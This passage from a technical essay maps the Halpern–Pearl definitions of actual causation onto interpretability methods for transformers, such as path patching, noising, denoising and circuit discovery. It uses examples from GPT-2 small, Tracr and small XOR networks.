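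The stories differ in ways that the equations leave out. Poison is a threat, a supervisor is a second killer, and the left-hand track is another way to the station. Attention heads have no such labels. We might call a later head a backup if it contributes 1 when the first head fails and 0 otherwise, and a suppressor if it contributes 0 when the first head fails and −1 otherwise. Either way, it contributes one unit less when the first head is active, and the two descriptions differ only by a constant. We could choose between them by treating zero as a head's default output, but zero is an arbitrary value for a head, as Wang and colleagues objected when discussing ablation.

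So we can't conclude from the circuit alone that the bodyguard's antidote is a spurious cause and the trainee's shot a real one. If a head has a large direct effect and no total effect, something downstream offsets it. Whether the head "caused" the answer depends on which story we think is the better comparison.

### A cause that no single path reveals

Freezing can also hide a cause. In Halpern's two-path example from the previous section, A sends the same signal through B and C, and either path alone is enough to produce the outcome D.

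In numbers, B = A, C = A and D = min(1, B + C). The total effect of A on D is 1, but its effect along each path, with the other frozen, is 0 because D is capped at 1. If D were B + C, each path would have an effect of 1, and the two would add up to the total effect of 2. A researcher can therefore detect this problem by checking whether the path effects add up to the total effect. This check doesn't detect the problem in the bodyguard example, because the effects of 1 along the direct path and −1 through the poison add up to the total effect of 0.

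The direction of the test matters too. Suppose A is actually 0, so D is also 0. If we raise A to 1 with C frozen at 0, D rises to 1, and the same happens if we freeze B instead. Denoising a corrupted run would find both paths, while noising the clean run would find neither.

Halpern sees no obvious way to repair Hitchcock's single-path definition while keeping frozen variables at their actual values. Hitchcock's weaker version, which uses a redundancy range, handles the case, but it lets frozen variables take non-actual values, and definitions that allow this have their own counterexamples.

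### Contingencies that never happened

In a different story about the bodyguard, the assassin decides not to poison the coffee. The bodyguard adds the antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Philosophers call this bogus prevention, and most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. The original and updated definitions count it as a cause because they let us suppose that the assassin did poison the coffee, in which case the victim's survival depends on the antidote.

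Under the modified definition, we can freeze the poison only at its actual value (absent), so the antidote makes no difference and isn't a cause on its own. But it is part of a cause, because adding the poison and removing the antidote together would kill the victim. Halpern finds this acceptable and grants that intuitions may differ.

This story also has the same equation as one about a forest fire. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. People readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, but not the antidote a cause of survival. A definition that allows non-actual contingencies counts both as causes, so it gives the wrong answer about the antidote. The modified definition gives a joint cause in both stories.

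A similar mistake could occur with a head that lowers the score of "Alice" on a prompt that never mentions Alice. Suppose a researcher freezes another head at a value from a prompt where it strongly promotes "Alice". The model's answer, "Mary", now depends on the suppressing head. The experiment shows that the suppressing head could protect the answer, but on the original prompt nothing promoted "Alice" enough to displace "Mary".

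Halpern discusses an election, due to Livengood, in which the mere availability of another option creates causes. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and nobody thinks B's voters caused A's victory. If we add a candidate C who receives no votes, B's voters become causes of A's victory under the original and updated definitions, but not under the modified one. Suppose that eight of A's voters had chosen C, which makes the count 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so another option is always available. Under the original and updated definitions, a head that promoted "John" could count as a cause of "Mary" merely because it might have promoted some third name.

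Weslake's three-switch lamp example has a spurious cause of the same kind, and a circuit version shows that the verdict depends on which outcome we choose. Suppose a model is confident whenever at least two of three heads promote the same name. Two of them promote "Mary" and the third promotes "John". If we patch one of the first two to promote "John", the model's confidence depends on the third head, so the updated definition counts that head as a cause of the confidence. It doesn't count the head as a cause of the majority for "Mary", because promoting "John" never contributes to that majority.

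### A verdict that changes with the variables

The railway switch example shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of variables. An engineer flips the switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Halpern compares three models of this story. Each has one variable for the flip and one for the arrival, but they describe the tracks differently.

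| Variables for the tracks | Is the flip a cause under the original and updated definitions? | Is it a cause under the modified definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Which track the train takes | No | No |
| Whether each track is blocked | Yes | No, but it is part of one |
| Whether the train is on each track | Yes | Yes |

In the first model, the train arrives whichever track it takes, so the flip makes no difference under any contingency. In the second, we can suppose that the left-hand track is blocked, and the train then arrives only because of the flip. The modified definition doesn't allow this supposition, since both tracks are actually clear. This solves the problem only partly, although Halpern considers it solved. If the switch isn't flipped and the left-hand track is blocked, the train doesn't arrive, but neither change alone would stop it. The flip and the clear left-hand track are therefore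 a joint cause. Halpern says elsewhere in the paper that parts of causes are often what people call causes in everyday language.

In the third model, the train is actually not on the left-hand track, so we can freeze that fact. If the engineer then doesn't flip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause under every version of the definition. This can't happen in the first model, because its single track variable always puts the train on one of the two tracks.

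An attention head can behave like the switch. Suppose that "Mary" appears twice in a prompt, that a head can copy the name from either place, and that an earlier component steers it to the second. If one variable records which place the head reads, the steering isn't a cause of the answer. If each attention weight is a separate variable, we can freeze the weight on the first "Mary" at its actual value, close to zero, and remove the steering. The head then reads neither "Mary" and the answer disappears, so the steering counts as a cause. But a head's weights across positions normally add up to 1, so this combination is abnormal in the same way as a train on neither track.

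### Variables for how it happened

Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. This happens to the lightning and the match from the previous section once the model has separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both. Removing the lightning would normally set the match-only variable to 1, but freezing that variable at its actual value of 0 prevents this, so there is no fire and the lightning is a cause by itself. The same argument works for the match.

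Another of Halpern's examples, from Glymour and colleagues, shows why one might add such variables. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes on the round-up.

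The first vote is a but-for cause, because if it had been different, the majority would have decided the outcome. The second vote isn't, because changing it would have made the last four voters agree against the first, whose vote would then have won. So only the first vote is a cause under the modified definition, although Halpern's intuition is that both are. If we add variables for which rule is in force, we can freeze the second rule as inactive. The majority would then decide if the second vote changed, so that vote becomes a cause too.

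A network may contain components that work like these added variables. Suppose one neuron in an MLP fires when two heads are both active, two other neurons each fire when a different one of the heads is active alone, and any of the three neurons is enough for the right answer. A researcher who treats the MLP as a single variable will find that the heads are a joint cause, but one who freezes individual neurons can hold one of the single-head neurons at 0 and find that each head is a cause by itself.

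Lee and Bareinboim cite a later theorem of Halpern's that a Halpern–Pearl verdict can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely as we add variables, even if the additions preserve every relation among the old variables. They also quote Hall's complaint that it is "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. They reply, as Halpern does, that a disagreement about causes then becomes a disagreement about which model better represents the situation, which people can argue about openly. This reply is reasonable if researchers choose their variables before looking at the results, but less reassuring if they can keep splitting components until a favoured head becomes a cause. Baumgartner's *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* addresses the problem by proposing a theory that uses no counterfactuals and includes a stability condition on what happens when a model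 gains variables.

### Restricting contingencies or dropping them

Some philosophers think these cases show that dependence is the wrong test, or at least not the only one needed. They think a cause should also *produce* its effect, by transmitting an influence through intermediate steps. Lee and Bareinboim describe an earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens along these lines, which requires that the cause produce the outcome and that its alternative not produce it too. This definition correctly rejects the railway switch as a cause, since either setting gets the train to its destination. But it also rejects Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would allow Billy's rock to break the bottle.

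Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines dependence with production. For X to be a cause, there must be an alternative value for X and a contingency such that:

- The outcome disappears when we change X under the contingency. The contingency may include only variables that changing X would leave alone, though it may set them to any value. No smaller part of the whole intervention can be enough to remove the outcome.
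- Some path leads from X to the outcome, and every intermediate variable on it changes and is itself a cause.
- The alternative value of X would not pass the same two tests if it were the actual one.

The first condition rules out the antidote that prompts the poisoning as a cause, because removing the antidote changes whether there is poison, so we can't freeze the poison. We can't freeze the train's position on the left-hand track for the same reason. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because Billy's decision to throw doesn't depend on hers and we may suppose that he didn't throw. The odd switch in Weslake's example doesn't count, because any contingency has to move one of the two matching switches, and moving either can turn off the lamp by itself.

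This rule would severely restrict interpretability research. Freezing a component at its actual value does nothing if the component wouldn't respond to a change in X, so every contingency that makes a difference must use a non-actual value. Researchers could ablate components that the head doesn't influence, but they couldn't freeze the later heads that respond to it, which provide most of the useful witnesses under the modified definition.

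The definition has counterexamples as well. Under it, the trainee assassin is not a cause, as we would expect from the shared equations, but the antidote in the bogus-prevention story is. Lee and Bareinboim reply that our reluctance to call the antidote a cause reflects what we consider normal, and they would add normality as a separate layer. For cases like the trainee, they suggest either making the outcome specific enough to record who killed the victim or treating the second person's choice as an independent act, as some legal doctrines do. The first suggestion could work for a network if we defined the outcome by which head supplied the answer. The second has no obvious counterpart, because a backup head doesn't make voluntary choices.

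Verdicts reached by freezing still depend on which variables the model includes. Let X be true when a switch sends the train to the right-hand track, which is always usable, and let Q be true when the left-hand track is usable. The train arrives if X ∨ (Q ∧ ¬X), which is logically equivalent to X ∨ Q. This is the same equation as in the forest fire example, so flipping the switch now counts as a cause. If we add a matching variable for the right-hand track, the flip is no longer a cause, as Lee and Bareinboim show with an equivalent electronic circuit.

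Andreas and Günther drop contingencies, so their account never requires a boulder that hovers without having fallen. They start from a causal model that leaves open whether the candidate cause and the effect occurred, and look for an active path by which the cause leads to the effect. The railway switch isn't a cause, because the equations guarantee that the train arrives and so no such model can leave the arrival open. But in the two-line model of the trainee and the supervisor, the equations also guarantee the victim's death. For the trainee to count as a cause, the model needs another variable, such as whether the supervisor is prepared to shoot.

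Andreas and Günther also claim an advantage for their account in a case where a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and the corporal obeys whoever has the higher rank. The corporal charges if the major orders it, or if the sergeant does and the major doesn't. This is logically equivalent to charging if either orders it, so a definition that treats equations only as tables of inputs and outputs can't identify the major's order alone as the cause. Their account can, because it also uses how someone writes the equation. However, two people can write the same function differently. For a neural network, the program at least specifies which steps the model performs, but we still have to decide which of them to treat as variables.

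### What intuitions about cases can establish

A counterexample is convincing only to readers who accept its verdict. Almost everyone agrees about Suzy and Billy, but Andreas and Günther describe a long disagreement about events with two sufficient causes. David Lewis thought there was no firm common-sense answer to whether each is a cause, and was willing to accept the best theory's answer. Others find it obvious that both are. Halpern doesn't think anyone can show convincingly that a definition is the right one, and aims only to show that it is useful. If Fischer is right that there are several concepts of actual causation, two people can give opposite verdicts without either being wrong.

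When two stories share an equation but people judge them differently, no rule for choosing what to freeze can reproduce both judgments unless it uses information from outside the model, or a model with more variables. In the stories, that information is about threats, choices and what normally happens. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an attention head, so our confidence about the bodyguard doesn't transfer to a circuit with the same equations.

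In the bodyguard's circuit, X has a total effect of 0 and an effect of 1 with T frozen, regardless of our intuitions about whether X is a cause. Readers who are given only the effect with T frozen will expect ablating X to change the output. The total effect alone doesn't show that X matters as soon as T stops responding to it.

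## Path patching translated into the definitions

Suppose that ablating head A changes a model's answer, and that a later component B reads A's output. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B boosts or partly cancels the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching A gives the same result in both cases if the rest of the model responds freely. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to let the change in A reach some components but not others, as we did by freezing the poison in the bodyguard's circuit. Path patching does this in a transformer. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, present it as a form of mediation analysis rather than a test for actual causes, but most of its steps have a counterpart in the definitions.

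### The four forward passes

Path patching needs an original prompt, such as the sentence about John and Mary, and a new prompt with three unrelated names in their place. It also needs a sender, the head h under test, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either an input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. A head's inputs are its query and keys, which determine the attention pattern, and its values, which are the content it copies.

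The procedure runs the model four times:

- **Pass A** runs the new prompt and stores every activation.
- **Pass B** runs the original prompt and stores every activation.
- **Pass C** runs the original prompt with h set to its value from pass A and every other head frozen at its value from pass B. The model recomputes its MLPs and normalization steps. The researcher records what each receiver would have computed.
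- **Pass D** runs the original prompt again with the receivers set to the values recorded in pass C. The model recomputes everything else, so h has its original value again.

The change in the logit difference between passes B and D measures the importance of the route from h to the receivers. If the receiver is the final residual stream, pass D only turns the recorded vector into logits, so pass C already contains the result.

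Wang and colleagues first used the final stream as the receiver. Patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer then head, both counted from 0), caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large increase. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads.

When there are several receivers, pass C records each one separately, so a change in one doesn't affect another. Head 10.0 is one layer after head 9.9, but in pass D its query keeps the value recorded in pass C even if 9.9's output changes. Wang and colleagues switched to ordinary patching when they needed to include interactions within a group of heads.

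Because the MLPs stay free, a head's "direct" effect includes any effect it has through an MLP. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) keeps this convention in tracing the same behaviour in the larger GPT-2 Medium. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) instead treats every MLP as a separate node. Its task is to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and its corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the first year with 01. Patching the path from MLP 10 to the logits changes what the logits receive from MLP 10, but the attention heads and MLP in layer 11 still receive MLP 10's original output. So two papers can both report direct effects while freezing different components.

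### A witness from the four passes

Pass B establishes AC1, because it shows that h had its value and that the outcome occurred. Let the outcome be that "Mary" scores above "John". Pass B also supplies the actual values w* of all the other heads, and pass A supplies the alternative value x′. With the final stream as the receiver, pass C then carries out the intervention in AC2(aᵐ):

[h ← x′, W ← w*], where W contains the other 143 heads.

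If "Mary" no longer scores above "John", (W, w*, x′) is a witness under the modified definition, and h is a cause under all three versions. This matches Wang and colleagues' use of "freezing", which they reserve for values from the same prompt without the intervention.

The MLPs and normalization steps are outside W, so they follow their equations, which the definition also allows. Treating MLPs as separate nodes adds some of them to W. h is a cause if either version of W works, but one may work where the other fails.

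A small network shows the procedure with numbers. Let

A = u, B = max(0, u − A), Y = 2A + 2B,

with u = 1 as the original input and u = 0 as the new one. Suppose the outcome of interest is that Y is at least 1.

| Setting | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, u = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New input, u = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u = 1, A set to 0, B recomputed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| u = 1, A set to 0, B frozen at its original 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

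Ablating A leaves Y at 2, so A isn't a but-for cause. Ablating A while freezing B at 0 makes Y fall to 0, so A is an actual cause, and the witness is W = {B} with w* = 0 and x′ = 0. B is 0 on both inputs, so comparing the activations stored in the two inputs' passes would not reveal that B can compensate for A. B becomes active only when A is ablated and u is still 1.

The translation is harder when the receivers are in the middle of the network. In pass D, the name movers' queries respond to the new value of h while everything else reads the original value. No intervention on h alone can produce this, because a variable in a causal model has only one value at a time. Freezing later heads doesn't solve the problem when a head reads both h and the name movers, because it can't respond to the name movers if we freeze it and also responds to h if we don't.

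If the variables are the components' inputs and outputs, pass D tests whether the queries caused the answer. It sets the queries to values that a change in h would produce, and if the answer changes, the queries were a but-for cause. To test h instead, we need a variable for what the name movers read from h, separate from what other components read from it.

### Edges as variables

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, provide such variables by copying parts of the network. Wherever several components read the same output, they give each reader its own copy of that output and of everything before it. They repeat this until every path has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which the signal can also skip:

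A(x) = f₀(x) + x, G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

This has four paths, so the expanded function has four inputs:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same, the expanded function gives the same output as the original network. Changing only x₃ alters the input f₁ receives from f₀ but not what f₀ contributes directly to the output. The number of paths doubles with each added layer. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, which makes about 16.8 million paths even before we split the attention layers into heads.

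In the small network with a backup, both Y and B read A. Let A₁ be the copy that Y reads and A₂ the copy that B reads, so that

Y = 2A₁ + 2 max(0, u − A₂).

With u = 1, setting only A₁ to 0 gives Y = 0, the same result as freezing B. Setting only A₂ to 0, which corresponds to pass D with B as the receiver, gives Y = 4 because the backup becomes active while A is still contributing. These effects of −2 and +2 cancel, so ablating A altogether leaves Y unchanged.

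With these copies as variables, pass D also gives a witness for A itself. We set A to 0 and freeze A₁ at its actual value of 1, so the change reaches only B. But the extra variables can change what counts as a cause, as they did for the railway switch. Suppose the outcome is Y being less than 3, and A can only be 0 or 1. In the original model, changing A to 0 gives Y = 2 or Y = 0, depending on whether we freeze B, so A isn't a cause of this outcome. In the model with copies, A is a cause, because Y can reach 4.

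Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the copies to test a whole set of paths at once. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter for a behaviour. Those paths receive the original input and all the others receive a corrupted input. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. Wang and colleagues instead corrupt the route under test and expect the output to change if that route matters. Their test corresponds to AC2(aᵐ). The hypothesis test is closer to the sufficiency check AC2(b), because it keeps the proposed cause at its actual value, gives the other variables non-actual values and requires the outcome to stay the same. In the small network, the hypothesis that only the path from u through A directly to Y matters passes perfectly, because Y is still 2 when the other paths receive u = 0.

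Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relate their method to Pearl's path-specific effects, not to actual causation. Path-specific effects measure how a change of input affects the output along chosen paths. They usually average over a dataset, but their variant closest to actual causation, path patching attribution, fixes one prompt and averages over many corrupted inputs. The Halpern–Pearl definitions need only one alternative value that makes the outcome disappear, and averaging could hide it.

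### Noising, denoising and the actual run

AC2(aᵐ) allows freezing only at actual values, but two prompts give two sets of values. Consider

Y = min(1, A + C),

where A and C are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If we freeze C at its clean value of 1, changing A from 1 to 0 leaves Y at 1. If we freeze C at its corrupted value of 0, the same change makes Y fall from 1 to 0.

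To explain the clean run's answer, we have to treat C = 1 as the actual value. A is then, like the lightning in the forest fire, only part of a cause under the modified definition but a cause by itself under the updated one. To explain why the corrupted run failed, we take A = 0 and C = 0 as the actual values. Setting either to 1 restores the answer, so each is a but-for cause of the failure.

An OR gate for success is therefore an AND gate for failure, and the reverse also holds:

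| How the answer depends on A and C | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Causes of the clean answer (modified definition) | Causes of the corrupted run's failure (modified definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No effect | Restores the answer | Only the two together | Each one |
| Both are needed (AND) | Removes the answer | No effect | Each one | Only the two together |

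Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs make separate contributions that add up. Noising and denoising can each detect ADDER gates. The researchers ran existing circuit-discovery methods in both directions on GPT-2 small and classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

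To check this on the task with John and Mary, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the predictions about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. The classification depends on comparing circuits of similar size, because if the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will be missing from the denoising circuit and be misclassified as AND connections.

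Denoising a late component can also restore an answer without showing what produced it. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising either word, the head, or the neuron removes the answer. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. In the corrupted run, the neuron's value is therefore a but-for cause of the failure, but the head's value isn't, because "Peace" is missing too.

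### One witness or any witness

Path patching to the logits tests only one set of frozen components, usually with one replacement value per prompt, so a null result leaves every other witness untested. In the OR example, freezing C at its clean value guarantees a null result for A. Path patching can also miss a but-for cause whose influence travels along two redundant paths, as in Halpern's example from the previous section.

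Strobel and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates whether a loan applicant will default. It gives one applicant, who has high expenses and negative cashflow, a risk score of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. Removing the negative cashflow also makes the bank's exposure unsecured in their causal model of the applicant, so the score stays above the threshold, and a test that froze nothing would miss this cause. If they freeze exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow does make the applicant low-risk.

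The algorithm searches all witnesses for input features that each take two values. For a set of proposed causes, it calculates bounds on the network's output for whole groups of freezing choices and discards a group if the bounds show that the outcome can't change. With 28 features, each of which can be a candidate cause, frozen or free, there are 3²⁸ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. The algorithm completed all its runs at this size within a limit of 180 seconds, but with 34 features every run timed out. Of the 115 runs it completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first one it finds will often give an incomplete explanation.

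This exhaustive search doesn't work for attention heads because their outputs are continuous. Strobel and colleagues note that finding every minimal cause is no longer a finite search when the variables are continuous.

In 2024, Mueller drew on the philosophical literature about counterfactuals to make the general argument that ablating components one at a time systematically misses causes when several components are each enough for an effect. The argument covers overdetermination, in which the components are active together like the lightning and the match, and preemption, which is how Mueller interprets backup heads.

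In cases of preemption, Mueller expects single ablations to find the normally active component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is imperfect, but in the small network above, B replaces A completely, so ablating A doesn't change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda think backups in real models usually compensate only partly, so ablation still detects the original component.

Mueller mainly recommends testing in both directions, and keeping a component if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it elsewhere produces the behaviour. This would find both inputs of an OR gate or an AND gate. Mueller also suggests searching over groups of components and using more varied prompts, since two components that respond to different things can look interchangeable on a narrow dataset.

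Mueller argues that missing a few components, even for the sake of a manageable search, could bias the results, because some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others. This seems right, though how much it matters in practice depends on how common redundancy is. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model and that effects usually add up. Chen and colleagues later found OR connections in GPT-2 small, which are some evidence that it occurs, but it's unclear whether both inputs were sufficient at once or one was a backup.

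The result of a search over groups can depend on the order of the tests. A greedy search corrupts connections one at a time and leaves each one corrupted if that makes little difference. For the OR gate, if the search starts with A, the answer doesn't change, so A stays corrupted. Corrupting C then destroys the answer, so the search keeps only C. If it starts with C, it keeps only A. Chen and colleagues repeated several searches with 30 random seeds. For the task with John and Mary, circuits of 1,000 connections found with one greedy method differed from each other by about 22 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 90.

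Mueller's second argument is that an output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A, as with the hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder. Path patching doesn't infer the last dependence from the first two, because pass D measures the effect on the final logits along the whole route. But a method that keeps only components that affect the output may leave out the steps that explain how an important component works.

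Mueller demonstrates this with the language model Pythia 70M. A previous circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for succession (the next item in a sequence) but nothing that led to it. Mueller applied the same method with this feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features for particular numbers, number lists and increasing sequences. In Halpern and Pearl's notation, Mueller changed the outcome φ, so different components became causes.

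### Continuous logits and yes-or-no outcomes

Wang and colleagues' experiments with the S-inhibition heads show how much a verdict can depend on the yes-or-no outcome we choose. They found that the heads carry two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. With both signals intact, the logit difference averaged 3.55. Reversing the name signal reduced it to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99.

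Suppose a single prompt followed these averages. If the outcome is that "Mary" scores above "John", the position signal is a but-for cause. The name signal isn't part of any cause under the modified definition, although reversing it halves the logit difference. In this respect, the name signal resembles company B in the 80-kilogram version of the pollution example. If the outcome is instead a logit difference of at least 3, both signals are causes.

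Researchers usually apply a threshold to the size of the effect instead. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, for example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep a connection if patching it changes the logits by more than τ in either direction. We can translate this by defining the outcome as the logits staying within τ of their clean values. Strobel and colleagues similarly define the outcome in their experiments on artificial data as the prediction staying within 0.3 of its original value.

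The logit difference staying near its clean value is a different outcome from the model giving the right answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 can be causes of the first, but they don't help the correct name win. They lower the logit difference, so corrupting them makes the correct name win by more. In the small network, B = 0 is likewise a cause of Y staying within 1 of its original value of 2, because Y would be 4 if B were 1, but it isn't a cause of Y being at least 1.

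A threshold can also exclude every contributor to a large effect. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to the logit difference and τ is 0.5. No single head passes the threshold, but removing any two lowers the difference by 0.6. Under the modified definition, each of the 45 pairs is a joint cause of the difference staying within 0.5 of its clean value. A search that tests heads one at a time would find none of these pairs.

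Some results depend on a ranking rather than a fixed threshold. Merullo and colleagues keep the top 2% of heads for each of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium and report that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads (78%). A different cut-off could give a different overlap.

One might object that these problems come from forcing a yes-or-no concept onto a continuous system. Mueller replies that researchers do this themselves when they use a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit.

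### Corrupted values and the sufficiency check

The sufficiency check matters once a method freezes components at corrupted values. Suppose a network has Y = C, and A has no influence on Y. If we set both A and C to 0, Y falls from 1 to 0, which satisfies AC2(a) for A. For the sufficiency check, we then set A back to 1 and keep C at 0. Y is still 0, so A isn't a cause.

Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a minor online source, proposes applying the definitions to model components to identify which ones caused the output on each prompt. But its version of AC2 lets the other components take any values and omits the sufficiency check. Taken literally, this version would make A a cause of Y in this example. It would also make almost any component of a language model a cause of the answer, provided that ablating some others removes the answer. AC3 wouldn't prevent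 this, because a single component has no smaller part to test.

The proposal suggests a search that starts with all other components ablated and restores them until the output depends on the candidate. Comparing the candidate's two values at that point would supply part of the missing check. However, the project lists the program as not yet implemented, so there are no results to assess.

Denoising includes part of the sufficiency check when we use it to explain the clean run's answer. The corrupted run, in which the answer is absent, satisfies AC2(a). Restoring the candidate's clean value and getting the answer back satisfies the first case of AC2(b). But this isn't enough. Suppose that B in the small network reads the input through another component, E:

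A = u, E = u, B = max(0, E − A), Y = 2A + 2B

In the clean run, A and E are 1, B is 0 and Y is 2. In the corrupted run, all four are 0. If we denoise E by restoring its clean value, B rises to 1 and Y returns to 2. E then appears to be sufficient for the answer, even though it contributed nothing in the clean run, where B was inactive.

The rest of AC2(b) rules out this mistake. If we keep E at 1 and A at 0 but return B to its clean value of 0, Y falls to 0, so E fails the condition. A satisfies it, because denoising A gives Y = 2 whether or not we return B or E to its clean value. The rock-throwing story has the same structure, with E as Billy's throw and B as his rock hitting the bottle.

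In this network, one extra run is enough to reject E. Confirming a cause could take up to 2ᵏ runs if k variables in Z have changed, and more under the updated definition. Researchers seldom do all these runs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as simply checking which patch restores the behaviour, and most of the circuit-discovery work that Chen, Yang and colleagues reviewed uses noising alone. Circuit faithfulness scores are closer to the full check, but they usually test a whole circuit under one setting of everything outside it.

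### Methods and matching clauses

In this table, the frozen set contains whatever the method holds fixed while testing the candidate, and the third column gives the run that supplies the values.

| Method | Frozen set | Frozen values | Matching clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one component | None | None | AC2(aᵐ) with W empty, the but-for test |
| Noising several components together | None | None | AC2(aᵐ) for a joint cause, with AC3 requiring tests of smaller groups |
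| Path patching from a head to the logits | All other heads | Clean | AC2(aᵐ) |
| Path patching to the logits with MLPs as separate nodes | All other heads and all MLPs off the path | Clean | AC2(aᵐ) with a larger W |
| Path patching from a head to a later head's query | All other routes out of the sender | Clean | AC2(aᵐ) in a model with edges as variables |
| Testing a hypothesised set of paths | All other paths | Corrupted | One case of AC2(b) |
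| Greedy search by noising | Connections already removed | Corrupted | AC2(a) and one case of AC2(b) |
| Denoising one component to explain the clean answer | Components that don't depend on it | Corrupted | AC2(a) and one case of AC2(b) |
| Denoising one component to explain the corrupted run's failure | None | None | AC2(aᵐ) with W empty, the but-for test |

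## Tests on small networks whose causes can be checked

Nobody has a complete list of the causes of any answer GPT-2 small gives, so researchers can't check a freezing rule against one. They can get such a list for a small network, either by writing an algorithm first and building a network that runs it, or by training a network so small that a computer can try every possibility.

### A network compiled from a program

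Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied two Tracr models in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The first, Reverse, outputs a sequence backwards. The second, X-Proportion, gives, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

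X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but the program needs neither the first head nor the second MLP. That leaves the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. The disputed part is the direct connection from the input to the second head. The head uses this connection only for each token's position, which is the same in every prompt.

The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation, which erases the positions and changes the output, but not under resample ablation, which leaves both unchanged.

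Conmy and colleagues had earlier used these models as a benchmark, taking the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit. They tested three discovery algorithms, all of which use or approximate resample ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues first adapted two of the algorithms to score connections instead of whole components. They then took the connections needed under resample ablation as the correct circuit, and all three algorithms recovered it perfectly on both models. The third algorithm, a greedy search called ACDC, already scored connections, so the new reference circuit explains its improvement.

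In Halpern's terms, the dispute is about which values a variable may take. Let P be the positional information that reaches the head. If P can only take values that some prompt produces, it has only one value, so there is no alternative x′ to test and P can't be a cause of anything. If P can also be zero, it is a but-for cause of the output. Hitchcock's dog bite became a cause of the explosion in the same way, once we allowed a mauling as a third possibility.

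Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine an optimal circuit unless we also specify the ablation. For X-Proportion, we have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Their conclusion seems right, and it suggests that a causal claim should state what the cause is being contrasted with. The output depends on whether the head has positional information, but not on which prompt the information came from.

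### Every circuit in a very small network

Unlike a compiled network, whose algorithm is known, a trained network may fit several algorithms, even if it is small enough to examine completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Flipping either input always flips the answer, so each input is a but-for cause of every output. They wanted to know whether the steps between input and output have a unique explanation.

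They listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one input's run into another's and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to neurons in the same network in 159 different ways.

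Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

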